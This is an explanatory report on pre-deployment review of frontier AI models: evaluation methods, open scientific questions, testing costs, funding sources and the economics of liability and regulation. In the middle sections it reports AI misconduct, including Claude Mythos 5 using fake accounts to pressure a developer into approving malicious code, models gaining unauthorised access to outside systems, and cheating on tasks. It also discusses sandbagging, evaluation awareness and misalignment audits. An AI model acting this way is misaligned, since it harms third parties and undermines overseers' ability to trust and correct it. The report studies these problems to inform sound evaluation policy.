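# Who should pay to resolve open scientific questions in pre-deployment AI review

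## What does pre-deployment review involve, and which questions can its science not yet answer?

Pre-deployment review is the examination of an AI model's risks before release. The developer, the company that trains the model, does most of the work, and outside evaluators and government bodies do the rest. The practice developed around "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time, because those are the models that could plausibly help someone break into a power grid or culture a pathogen.

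Evaluators can measure a good deal about a model, but a release decision often depends on an open question, meaning a scientific question about AI evaluation that no validated method can yet answer. The companies that build the models, the regulators that review them, or public research funders could pay for the research needed to answer these questions. Who should pay depends partly on what the money would buy.

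### From the end of training to release

Companies differ in the order of the steps, and some start testing while training is still under way, but the sequence is roughly this.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. Testers give it exam questions, software projects or simulated break-ins and score the results. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A review can involve many benchmarks. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, the model's developer, Anthropic, supplied scores on 212.

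In safeguard tests, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's protections. These include its training to refuse dangerous requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs to block what the refusals miss. In capability tests, testers often remove the same protections to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, removed the protections when it tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5.

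The developer then writes an argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers several models. It deals with misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Outsiders may check some of this. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed one Anthropic employee. METR worked unpaid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

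The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it with tighter safeguards, or wait. The developer usually makes this decision and can hold its product back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found large gains in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

### One question, three costs

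Consider a question that every frontier developer faces: does the model help a novice make a biological weapon?

Model testing means running existing tests on one model. The most direct test here is an uplift trial. Researchers recruit people without laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how the two groups do on the same tasks. The tasks have to be stand-ins, such as a written plan or a procedure on a harmless organism. The money pays for participants, laboratory time and staff, and each new model needs a new trial. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for his company's strong biological safeguards.

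Review means checking that evidence and deciding what it shows. Reviewers ask whether the novices had long enough with the model, whether the testers removed its safeguards, and whether the trial was big enough. Suppose that 5% of unaided novices would finish the task and that the model raises this to 15%. A trial with 50 people in each group would probably find no statistically significant difference. To have the customary 80% chance of finding one, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group. A developer could report "no significant uplift" from the small trial in good faith, and a reviewer has to notice that such a trial could miss even a tripling of the success rate. Review takes experts' time and access to hazardous results.

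Method research creates or validates tests that any developer could use. In the weapons example, somebody has to find out whether success on the harmless stand-in predicts success on the real thing, or whether a cheap set of written questions could replace a trial that takes months. The answers would apply to more than one model. A developer that designs a new trial for its own product is doing some method research along with its model testing, so the costs are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. The distinction still matters for payment because the whole industry can use a validated test, unlike the result of testing one company's model.

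### What the tests cannot yet show

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by writing good instructions, supplying tools, allowing many attempts and sometimes training the model further. A model that passes a test can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers didn't get the model to do it with this set-up, and an attacker with six months to work on it might do better.

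It is harder to elicit a model's full abilities when the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and on information that Anthropic supplied.

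A model might also underperform on purpose. METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this by having an AI system read the model's written reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it found many instances of cheating. The check is reliable only to the extent that a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answers.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a related problem because the model may then behave differently. Good conduct in a test therefore does not show how the model acts when it takes the situation for real. In AISI's work with Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better.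 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations predict the same clean transcripts but lead to opposite conclusions about release.

The direction of the error from test awareness is uncertain too, because it may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believed those instructions may have behaved worse than it would have if it had thought the setting was real. METR's (2026) main disagreement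 with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness may weaken the alignment assessment.

Validity concerns whether a score measures the risk it is supposed to measure. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a compact model of what goes wrong. They write a benchmark score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the quality the tester cares about, $\xi$ is systematic bias, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the benchmark's power to tell models apart. Halve $B$ and the variance of the noise quadruples. $B$ falls as models improve, because a task that every model solves no longer separates them, and it falls when the answers leak into training data. Leaks also feed $\xi$, since a memorised answer inflates the score.

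Both problems occur in practice. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a task collection that METR draws on, have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of these are in the subset METR used. On the alignment side, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. For the weapons question, the worry about $\xi$ is more basic. A model may do well on a written virology exam while the real obstacle for a novice is the lab work, which takes steady hands and months of failed cultures. Recruiting more participants or adding more exam questions reduces the random error but not the bias, and finding the bias requires method research.

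Another open question is how well tests predict real use. A safeguard test shows how a classifier performed on the day, in the configuration tested. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, according to a security blogger's reading (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, users and operating conditions that the evaluators examined, and would have them look again when the model changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. METR (2026) has come to regard periodic assessment of a whole company as more promising than a review of each model at release. That may well be right, and periodic assessment does shorten the time for which anyone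 has to rely on a prediction from tests, but it does not provide a way to make that prediction.

Even if all of this went well, reviewers would still have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough. If AISI's 43 runs had contained no bad behaviour, the result would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a model that misbehaves in nearly 7% of runs. For a product with millions of users, that would mean a great many incidents. Whether a reviewer should ask for 400 runs or 40,000 depends on how bad the incidents are and whether the runs resemble real use, and so on the questions above.

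Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at level four they can rule out material deception by the company. The best current practice reaches level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible. The scale rates how much confidence an audit deserves, but it does not establish how much confidence a regulator needs before a release. Reviewers and developers already disagree about how much is enough. METR (2026), for example, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

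### A review that might have missed a higher risk

The August report's section on misalignment shows how these gaps combine. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of does little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know of is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of the results. Anthropic rates each line, on its own, as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. Models that are good at recognising tests would weaken that independence, because the same skill could make both the alignment assessment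 and the record of earlier models unreliable. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations the possibility that its models have more evaluation awareness than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on METR's behalf in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that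 the available methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Without knowing the assessment's detection rate, a reviewer cannot tell how much a clean result should reassure them. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the assessment, which never raises false alarms, finds nothing. If it catches nine in ten such models, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 1%. If it catches one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

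More model testing with the same methods would not help much. More review might help, since examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR has since had far more access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence also had several plausible readings. Researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to interpret it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

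The remaining work is research into assessment methods. For example, researchers can train a known flaw into a model and count how often an assessment team finds it. This research is somewhat urgent because a judgement of low risk based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

### Paying for evidence and bearing the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the rule that says who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It is easy to confuse with the question of who pays for the evidence, partly because a phrase like "developers should have to prove their models safe" covers both. The two can come apart. Suppose an uplift trial ends without a clear answer:

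| Who pays for the trial | Who bears the burden of proof | Result of an inconclusive trial |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The developer has paid and cannot release |
| Developer | Regulator | The developer has paid and can release |
| Public | Developer | Taxpayers have paid and the developer cannot release |
| Public | Regulator | Taxpayers have paid and the developer can release |

METR's October review would lead to different decisions depending on who had the burden of proof. If the developer had to show that its models were safe, they would fail, because the report was "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. If a regulator had to show that the models were dangerous, they would pass, because the best guess was that the risk was low. Neither result would depend on who paid for the reviewers' time.

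## What does evaluation cost, and who pays for it now?

One automated attempt at a test task can cost less than $2, while timing skilled people on a single set of long tasks may cost $1 million. Developers pay for most of the testing of their own models. Developers, universities, donors and governments all help fund new test methods, where costs seem to be rising fastest.

### What the tests cost

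Computing often costs less than the other parts of an evaluation. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running existing benchmarks like this is model testing. The cost rises with the length of the task and the number of attempts. If one attempt at a long hacking exercise used $100 of computing, 400 attempts would cost $40,000 and 40,000 would cost $4 million, so the price depends heavily on how much evidence a reviewer considers enough.

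Tests cost more to make when they require specialists. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The main set has 448 questions, so each cost about $220. This was method research that its makers paid for once, and any developer can now run the questions for the price of the computing.

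Human baselines cost even more. A baseline records how well a skilled person does on a task and how long they take. Without one, a model's success on a new task is hard to interpret. METR uses baselines to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The LessWrong post estimates that two baselines for each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and cost more than $1 million.

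That figure is an estimate, not a bill. It implies more than $310 an hour, which looks high if it covers only wages. At $150 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost $480,000. But some people fail or give up, and METR would presumably have to pay them too. If half of the attempts failed, the total would again be near $1 million. Baselines are also method research, because evaluators can reuse one set for every model they test on those tasks.

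An uplift trial is an expensive kind of model testing. The trial described earlier, with about 140 novices in each group, needs 280 people. If each spends 80 hours in the laboratory at $25 an hour, their pay comes to $560,000, not including laboratory rent, materials or supervisors.

Each new model needs its own trial, so a cheap substitute would be valuable if researchers could show that it predicts the full trial's result. If, for example, the validation research cost $3 million and the substitute saved $500,000 per model, the research would pay for itself after six models. The industry as a whole produces six frontier models quickly, though a single developer might take a while.

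Prices for review are the hardest to find. Brundage and colleagues explain that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Anthropic paid METR no fee for assessing Mythos 5.1, and METR had to cover its own staff's time.

### Why longer tasks push prices up

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

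Evaluators need tasks that a model fails to put an upper bound on its ability, so they need longer tasks as the model's time horizon grows. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons take a human contractor eight hours or less. Two baselines for each of 50 such tasks would take at most 800 hours, a quarter of the time needed for the 32-hour tasks.

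A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend held, tasks at the edge of the best public models' ability would take a skilled person around 270 hours by late 2027, and baselines for the same number of tasks would need ten times as many paid hours. The horizon would pass 32 hours within a month, so even the 32-hour tasks would not stay hard for long.

Money cannot fully solve this, because a 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven working weeks, and the horizon would grow by about another third in that time. Evaluators could hire more people to work in parallel, but each baseline would still take that long.

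Pay per hour probably rises too, because fewer people can write or complete the hardest tasks. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model of benchmarks that each further step in a test item's difficulty adds more to its cost than the one before, so keeping a benchmark useful costs more as AI models improve. The assumption is plausible, and they support it with data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour. The data show a premium for evaluation work that calls for a lot of judgement and is hard to reduce to rules.

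Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, within eighteen months of its introduction. A $1 million benchmark costs about $56,000 per month of use if it stays useful for eighteen months, and $250,000 per month if it lasts only four.

Evaluators can reduce these costs by having AI systems draft tasks and by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take instead of paying someone to do it. The LessWrong post also raises the possibility of generating hard benchmarks with less human work. But an expert's estimate may be far off, and AI-written tasks may be hard in ways that have little to do with the risk. Somebody has to check these shortcuts against real baselines before reviewers can rely on them, which is also method research.

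The trend does not apply equally to every test. Safeguard tests, such as those for jailbreak resistance, avoid the problem with baselines because they do not require timing humans. A large frontier developer can afford even $10 million for a set of baselines, but a university laboratory or nonprofit evaluator might not be able to.

### Developers, contractors and donors

Developers also fund some research on testing methods through the budgets of their own testing teams, but they decide which questions to study and whether competitors may see the answers. A test developed for one product may never become usable across the industry.

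According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company either gives outside evaluators access voluntarily or commissions and pays them. Voluntary access does not create incentives for independent evaluation and can still come with limits on what the evaluator reports, while payment can create a conflict of interest. They also cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very short timelines. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, so they have an interest in how the market develops, but METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 are consistent with the reports of short timelines.

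METR has relied on donations. As of 2025 it had taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they had given it free model access and computing credits. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED, announced about $17 million for METR in 2024. That is a large grant for this field, but it would pay for at most 17 sets of baselines at $1 million each, or only one if the price rose tenfold.

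Free access to an unreleased model can be worth more to an evaluator than cash, since nobody can buy that access and the developer chooses who gets it. An evaluator that refuses payment can therefore still depend on the goodwill of the company it evaluates, and might hesitate to publish something if that would mean losing access to the next model.

Donations cannot fund every evaluator. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Their author list includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator of frontier models, though they caution that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

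A more conventional market for paid assurance is also growing. The accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a joint product that combines SOC 2, an established type of security examination, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step but warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller companies. This work is model testing and review, and it relies on tests that someone else has already shown to be sound.

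Governments fund some testing through institutes such as AISI. Developers and foundations have also paid into the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped set up.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with privileges similar to an employee's and see models before release. Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's announcement as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation.

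So far, the developer selects the evaluator, and in the Accenture arrangement it also pays. Control over publication is less settled. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto METR's October review but did not use it. When a developer has a veto, the public cannot tell how many reviews it has blocked.

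The main benefit of embedding an evaluator is better access. Someone who can read internal messages and watch training runs can check claims that an outsider with a questionnaire and one interview must largely take on trust. But access does not supply missing methods, as METR found at Anthropic in October. The fee for an embedded evaluator covers review and perhaps some model testing. It would cover method research only if the contract gave the evaluator time to develop new tests and permission to share them with the company's competitors.

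### The White House framework and the auditor deadline

The US government has added two voluntary arrangements. The older is a framework for testing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under that order, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported.

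A group of AI policy advocates had asked President Trump for the text the day before, in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If that is right, developers may have little choice about submitting their models. Without the text, outsiders could not check this or see whether the government or the developer would pay for the testing.

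The auditor deadline comes from the other arrangement, an accord the White House released on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to four points on internal controls and independent assessment. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

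The accord originally had no dates. The companies later agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

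The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is a little odd. The companies also set those standards themselves, so an auditor might spend its first contract checking whether a company met its own standards.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do assessments. Still, Duball also describes the accord's assessment requirements as broad, which fits Desai's reading.

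None of the dated commitments mentions research on evaluation methods. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but if those tests cannot reveal a model that underperforms on purpose, a bigger audit budget would not fix them. Brundage and colleagues treat such research as a separate expense. They want philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to invest in research and pilot projects that would make their two highest levels of assurance feasible.

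The money now comes from these sources:

| Payer | What the money buys | Sum, where known | Is method research covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through their own staff | Most model testing, and the risk reports | – | Partly, on questions the company chooses |
| Developers, through hired evaluators and auditors | Review and some model testing | Contract terms are rarely public | Not in the White House's dated commitments |
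| Developers, in kind | Model access and computing credits for outside evaluators | – | Indirectly, when evaluators use them to develop tests |
| Donors and foundations | METR's staff, tasks and baselines | About $17 million announced for METR in 2024 | Yes |
| Academic groups and their funders | Benchmarks and systems for running them | About $100,000 for GPQA; about $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs | Yes |
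| Governments | Model testing and research at public institutes such as AISI | – | Partly |

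## Why might developers test too little, and regulators demand too much?

A company deciding how much to test weighs the cost of testing against what it would itself lose if something went wrong. Many of the people its AI model could hurt are neither customers nor shareholders, so it may test too little. Economists call harm to such outsiders an externality. A regulator may demand too much testing, because it could be blamed for a disaster while somebody else pays for the tests.

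### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $20 million test would avert the harm 80% of the time, by exposing the danger early enough for the developer to fix it. The expected harm is $100 million, so the test is worth $80 million to society. If the developer bears only a tenth of any loss, the test is worth just $8 million to it, so it skips the test and leaves society $60 million worse off. The developer would recoup the cost of the test only if it bore at least a quarter of any loss.

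Prices partly correct developers' incentive to test too little. Customers who expect a model to leak their data will pay less for it, so the developer has a reason to fix the leak. But if hackers use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and the hospital was never a customer, it cannot push the price down. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that the law should make firms pay only for harm to third parties. But customers can allow only for risks they know about, and when a scientific question is open, nobody knows how large the risk is.

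The usual legal remedy is liability, which makes the developer pay for the damage afterwards. A developer that expected to pay the whole $10 billion would value the test at $80 million and run it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why liability can fail. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, since they cannot lose more than they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

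Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined this with a second problem, that victims may not sue. Society wants a firm to choose its spending on care, $x$, to minimise

$$x + p(x)\,h$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident and $h$ is the harm it would do. A firm with assets $y$, whose victims would sue with probability $q$, instead minimises

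$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

A developer with $2 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued therefore acts as if the $10 billion disaster would cost $1 billion, one-tenth of the full amount, as in the example.

The largest developers could pay for $10 billion in harm, so the chance of a lawsuit matters more for them than the limit of their assets. Shavell points out that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace to its source or spread over many people. Both could easily happen with AI. For example, someone who falls for a machine-written scam email will probably never learn which model wrote it. If the harm were $1 trillion, most developers couldn't pay for all of it, so their assets would again limit how much they could lose.

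A developer's incentive to test also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. In the example, the test would cut the developer's expected payment from $10 million to $2 million under strict liability, but to zero under negligence, provided that courts accepted the test as proper care. Under negligence, the developer would therefore run the test if it expected a disaster to cost it at least $2 billion, rather than $2.5 billion. But a court has to know what proper care is. If no validated test for a danger exists, a victim will struggle to show that the developer should have run one.

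Insurance alone does not solve this problem. Shavell's person with $30,000 might reasonably decide not to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. When firms do insure, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firms are. To charge less for safer AI models, an insurer needs a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, so it faces the same open questions as a reviewer. Major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

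### Reasons not to look

A test that finds a flaw can cost a developer far more than the price of the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious flaw, and that finding the flaw would force a three-month delay costing $300 million. Testing then costs $30 million on average, plus the price of the test. If the developer would expect to pay $100 million in damages for unknowingly releasing a flawed model, releasing without testing costs only $10 million on average.

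A bad test result can hurt a developer because of how other people react to it. Staff may leak the result, a regulator may block the release, or the company may have publicly promised to hold back any model that fails. A memo showing that the company knew of a danger is also more useful to a victim's lawyer than proof that it never checked. If the developer could quietly ignore the result and release the model anyway, it would lose only the price of the test. Rules that force developers to disclose bad results are sensible, but they can discourage optional tests.

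In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about their own risks. Firms pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the risk, and knowing about it helps them choose the right precautions. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a firm can be liable for failing to investigate.

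*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) added insurance to this analysis. In its model, a firm does not know whether its activity is dangerous or safe, but can find out for free. Knowing helps the firm choose precautions, but may also mean a much higher premium. Suppose one activity in ten is dangerous, and the fair premium is $100 million for a dangerous activity and $1 million for a safe one. A firm that stays ignorant pays about $11 million, while a firm that finds out has a 10% chance of paying $100 million. A firm that dislikes risk enough will therefore turn down the free information.

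A large company with diversified shareholders has less reason to fear that gamble than a small one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also say their analysis does not cover non-monetary penalties, which nobody can insure against. The threat of a blocked release is therefore a separate reason not to test, and probably the more important one for a frontier developer.

A regulator can make a test compulsory so that a developer cannot choose to avoid learning the result. But the regulator can only require tests that exist, and a developer can still decline to fund research on new tests that might make its own model look bad.

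### Racing, and research that rivals can use

Competition can keep developers from running tests they would otherwise run. Suppose the $20 million test would save each of two developers $30 million in expected losses, so each would run it if it had no rival. The test takes six weeks, and if only one developer runs it, the other reaches customers first and takes $100 million of its business. Each developer therefore does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both skip it, although each would be $10 million better off if both tested.

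A rule that bound both developers would solve this, and they might even welcome it. It would be less attractive if a third developer, perhaps in another country, could ignore it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites industry insiders who said the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

Research on testing methods can go unfunded for a different reason. Suppose a $20 million study would validate a cheaper test and save each of five developers $6 million. Together they would save $30 million, $10 million more than the study costs, but no developer will spend $20 million alone to save $6 million. The study's result is a public good, meaning that many can use it at once and those who didn't pay cannot easily be kept from using it. If all five split the cost equally, each pays $4 million and comes out $2 million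 ahead. But any one of them would gain more by letting the other four pay $5 million each. If two try this, the remaining three would have to pay about $6.7 million each, which is more than the study would save them, so it isn't funded.

A developer could pay for the study and keep the result secret, but it would still gain only $6 million, and reviewers have little reason to trust a secret method. A developer might fund the study alone if it tested enough models for the answer to save it, say, $25 million. The problem is worst when many companies would each benefit modestly from the answer.

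The $6 million also includes only the developers' own savings. If a better test would protect outsiders as well, even five developers who cooperated perfectly would fund too little research. Full liability would make them take outsiders' losses into account, but each would still prefer that the others pay for the research.

### A model of testing and release

Guerreiro and colleagues study the first of these problems in an economic model with one developer, $N$ households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everybody or beta test it with a limited group. In the second, it can use what it has learned to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it. Each user causes some harm to every household, including those that do not use the system, and nobody knows in advance how much.

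Let $v$ be what the system is worth to a user, after subtracting any harm that users expect it to do to them. The developer can charge $v$. Let $e$ be the expected harm that one more user does to each household. Leaving aside what a trial might teach, society gains from a release only if

$$v \ge (N + \chi)\,e$$

where $\chi$ is the developer's own exposure to the harm, compared with a household's. The developer releases if $v \ge \chi e_d$, where $e_d$ is its own estimate of $e$, which may be too optimistic.

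Suppose there are 100 households, the system is worth $20 to each user, and the developer is as exposed to harm as one household. Society should then accept at most about 20 cents of harm per household from each user. A developer with the same estimate of the harm would release the system to everyone, without a trial, as long as that figure was no more than $20.

When the developer does run a trial, it enrols too many people. The trial is itself a small release, and every participant adds to the harm. A trial with $\mu$ users produces information with probability $(\mu/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\kappa$ is the number that guarantees an answer and $\alpha$ is less than one, so the first participants raise the probability most. If the developer's ratio of expected benefit to cost is twice society's and $\alpha$ is one half, it enrols four times as many people as is best for society, up to the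 limit of $\kappa$. Benchmarks and properly contained laboratory tests do not expose the public, so this result applies mainly to early-access programmes. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

They then compare remedies. A tax equal to the actual harm, which works like full liability, leads to the right decisions if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. It fails if the developer is too optimistic, because the developer then underestimates the tax it will owe. In the $10 billion example, a fully liable developer that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% values the test at $8 million, the same as a developer that puts the chance at 1% but bears only a tenth of the loss. Even if the developer and the regulator agree, the tax fails if the developer cannot owe more than its revenue.

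The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. This settles the size of the bill, but an optimistic developer also expects good news from a trial, so it still wants the trial to be too large. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

The solution in the model is to limit the number of users in the trial, then approve or withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer wants a trial at least as large as the limit and so fills it. If a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes an AI model's weights for anyone to download, the regulator permits or forbids it at the start.

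| Remedy | When it works in the model | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, or a tax on actual harm | The developer judges the risk as the regulator does and can pay in full | The developer is too optimistic, or its liability has a cap |
| A tax on expected harm | The regulator knows the developer's beliefs, and the developer can pay | The developer hides its beliefs, or a cap on what it owes makes large trials too cheap |
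| A compulsory trial, then approval | The regulator judges the risk correctly and sees the results | The regulator misjudges the risk |

The last entry in the table is an inference from how Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare. They use the regulator's beliefs, so their proof that approval works best assumes the regulator is right about the risk. A regulator that overestimated the harm tenfold would use the same powers to block useful products.

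The model also does not settle who should pay for testing, because it leaves out the fixed costs of a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that with those costs, some systems would be neither tested nor released. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out races between developers and research they might share.

### When the regulator does not pay for the test

The $20 million test in the earlier example removes 80% of the $100 million expected harm. If two more tests were available at the same price, the second would halve the remaining expected harm, a gain of $10 million, and the third would halve it again, a gain of $5 million. Society should stop after the first test, because each of the others costs more than the harm it prevents. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss would run none, because even the first test would save it only $8 million. A regulator that is held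 responsible only for harm and pays for none of the testing would want all three, plus any further test that reduced the harm.

One test leaves society $60 million better off than no tests, and three leave it $35 million better off, so in this example the overcautious regulator who demands three still does less damage than the developer who runs none. Delay can reverse that. If each test takes a month, and the public loses $30 million of benefit for every month without the product, one test still yields a gain of $30 million, but three produce a loss of $55 million.

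A regulator might ignore the harm caused by delay because nobody blames it for lost benefits. When an approved model hurts people, reporters can find them and legislators can ask who approved it. If a delayed model would have helped a chemist find a drug a year sooner, the patients who went without it do not know they lost anything. Economists have made this argument mostly about drug approval, where they have tried to measure the effects.

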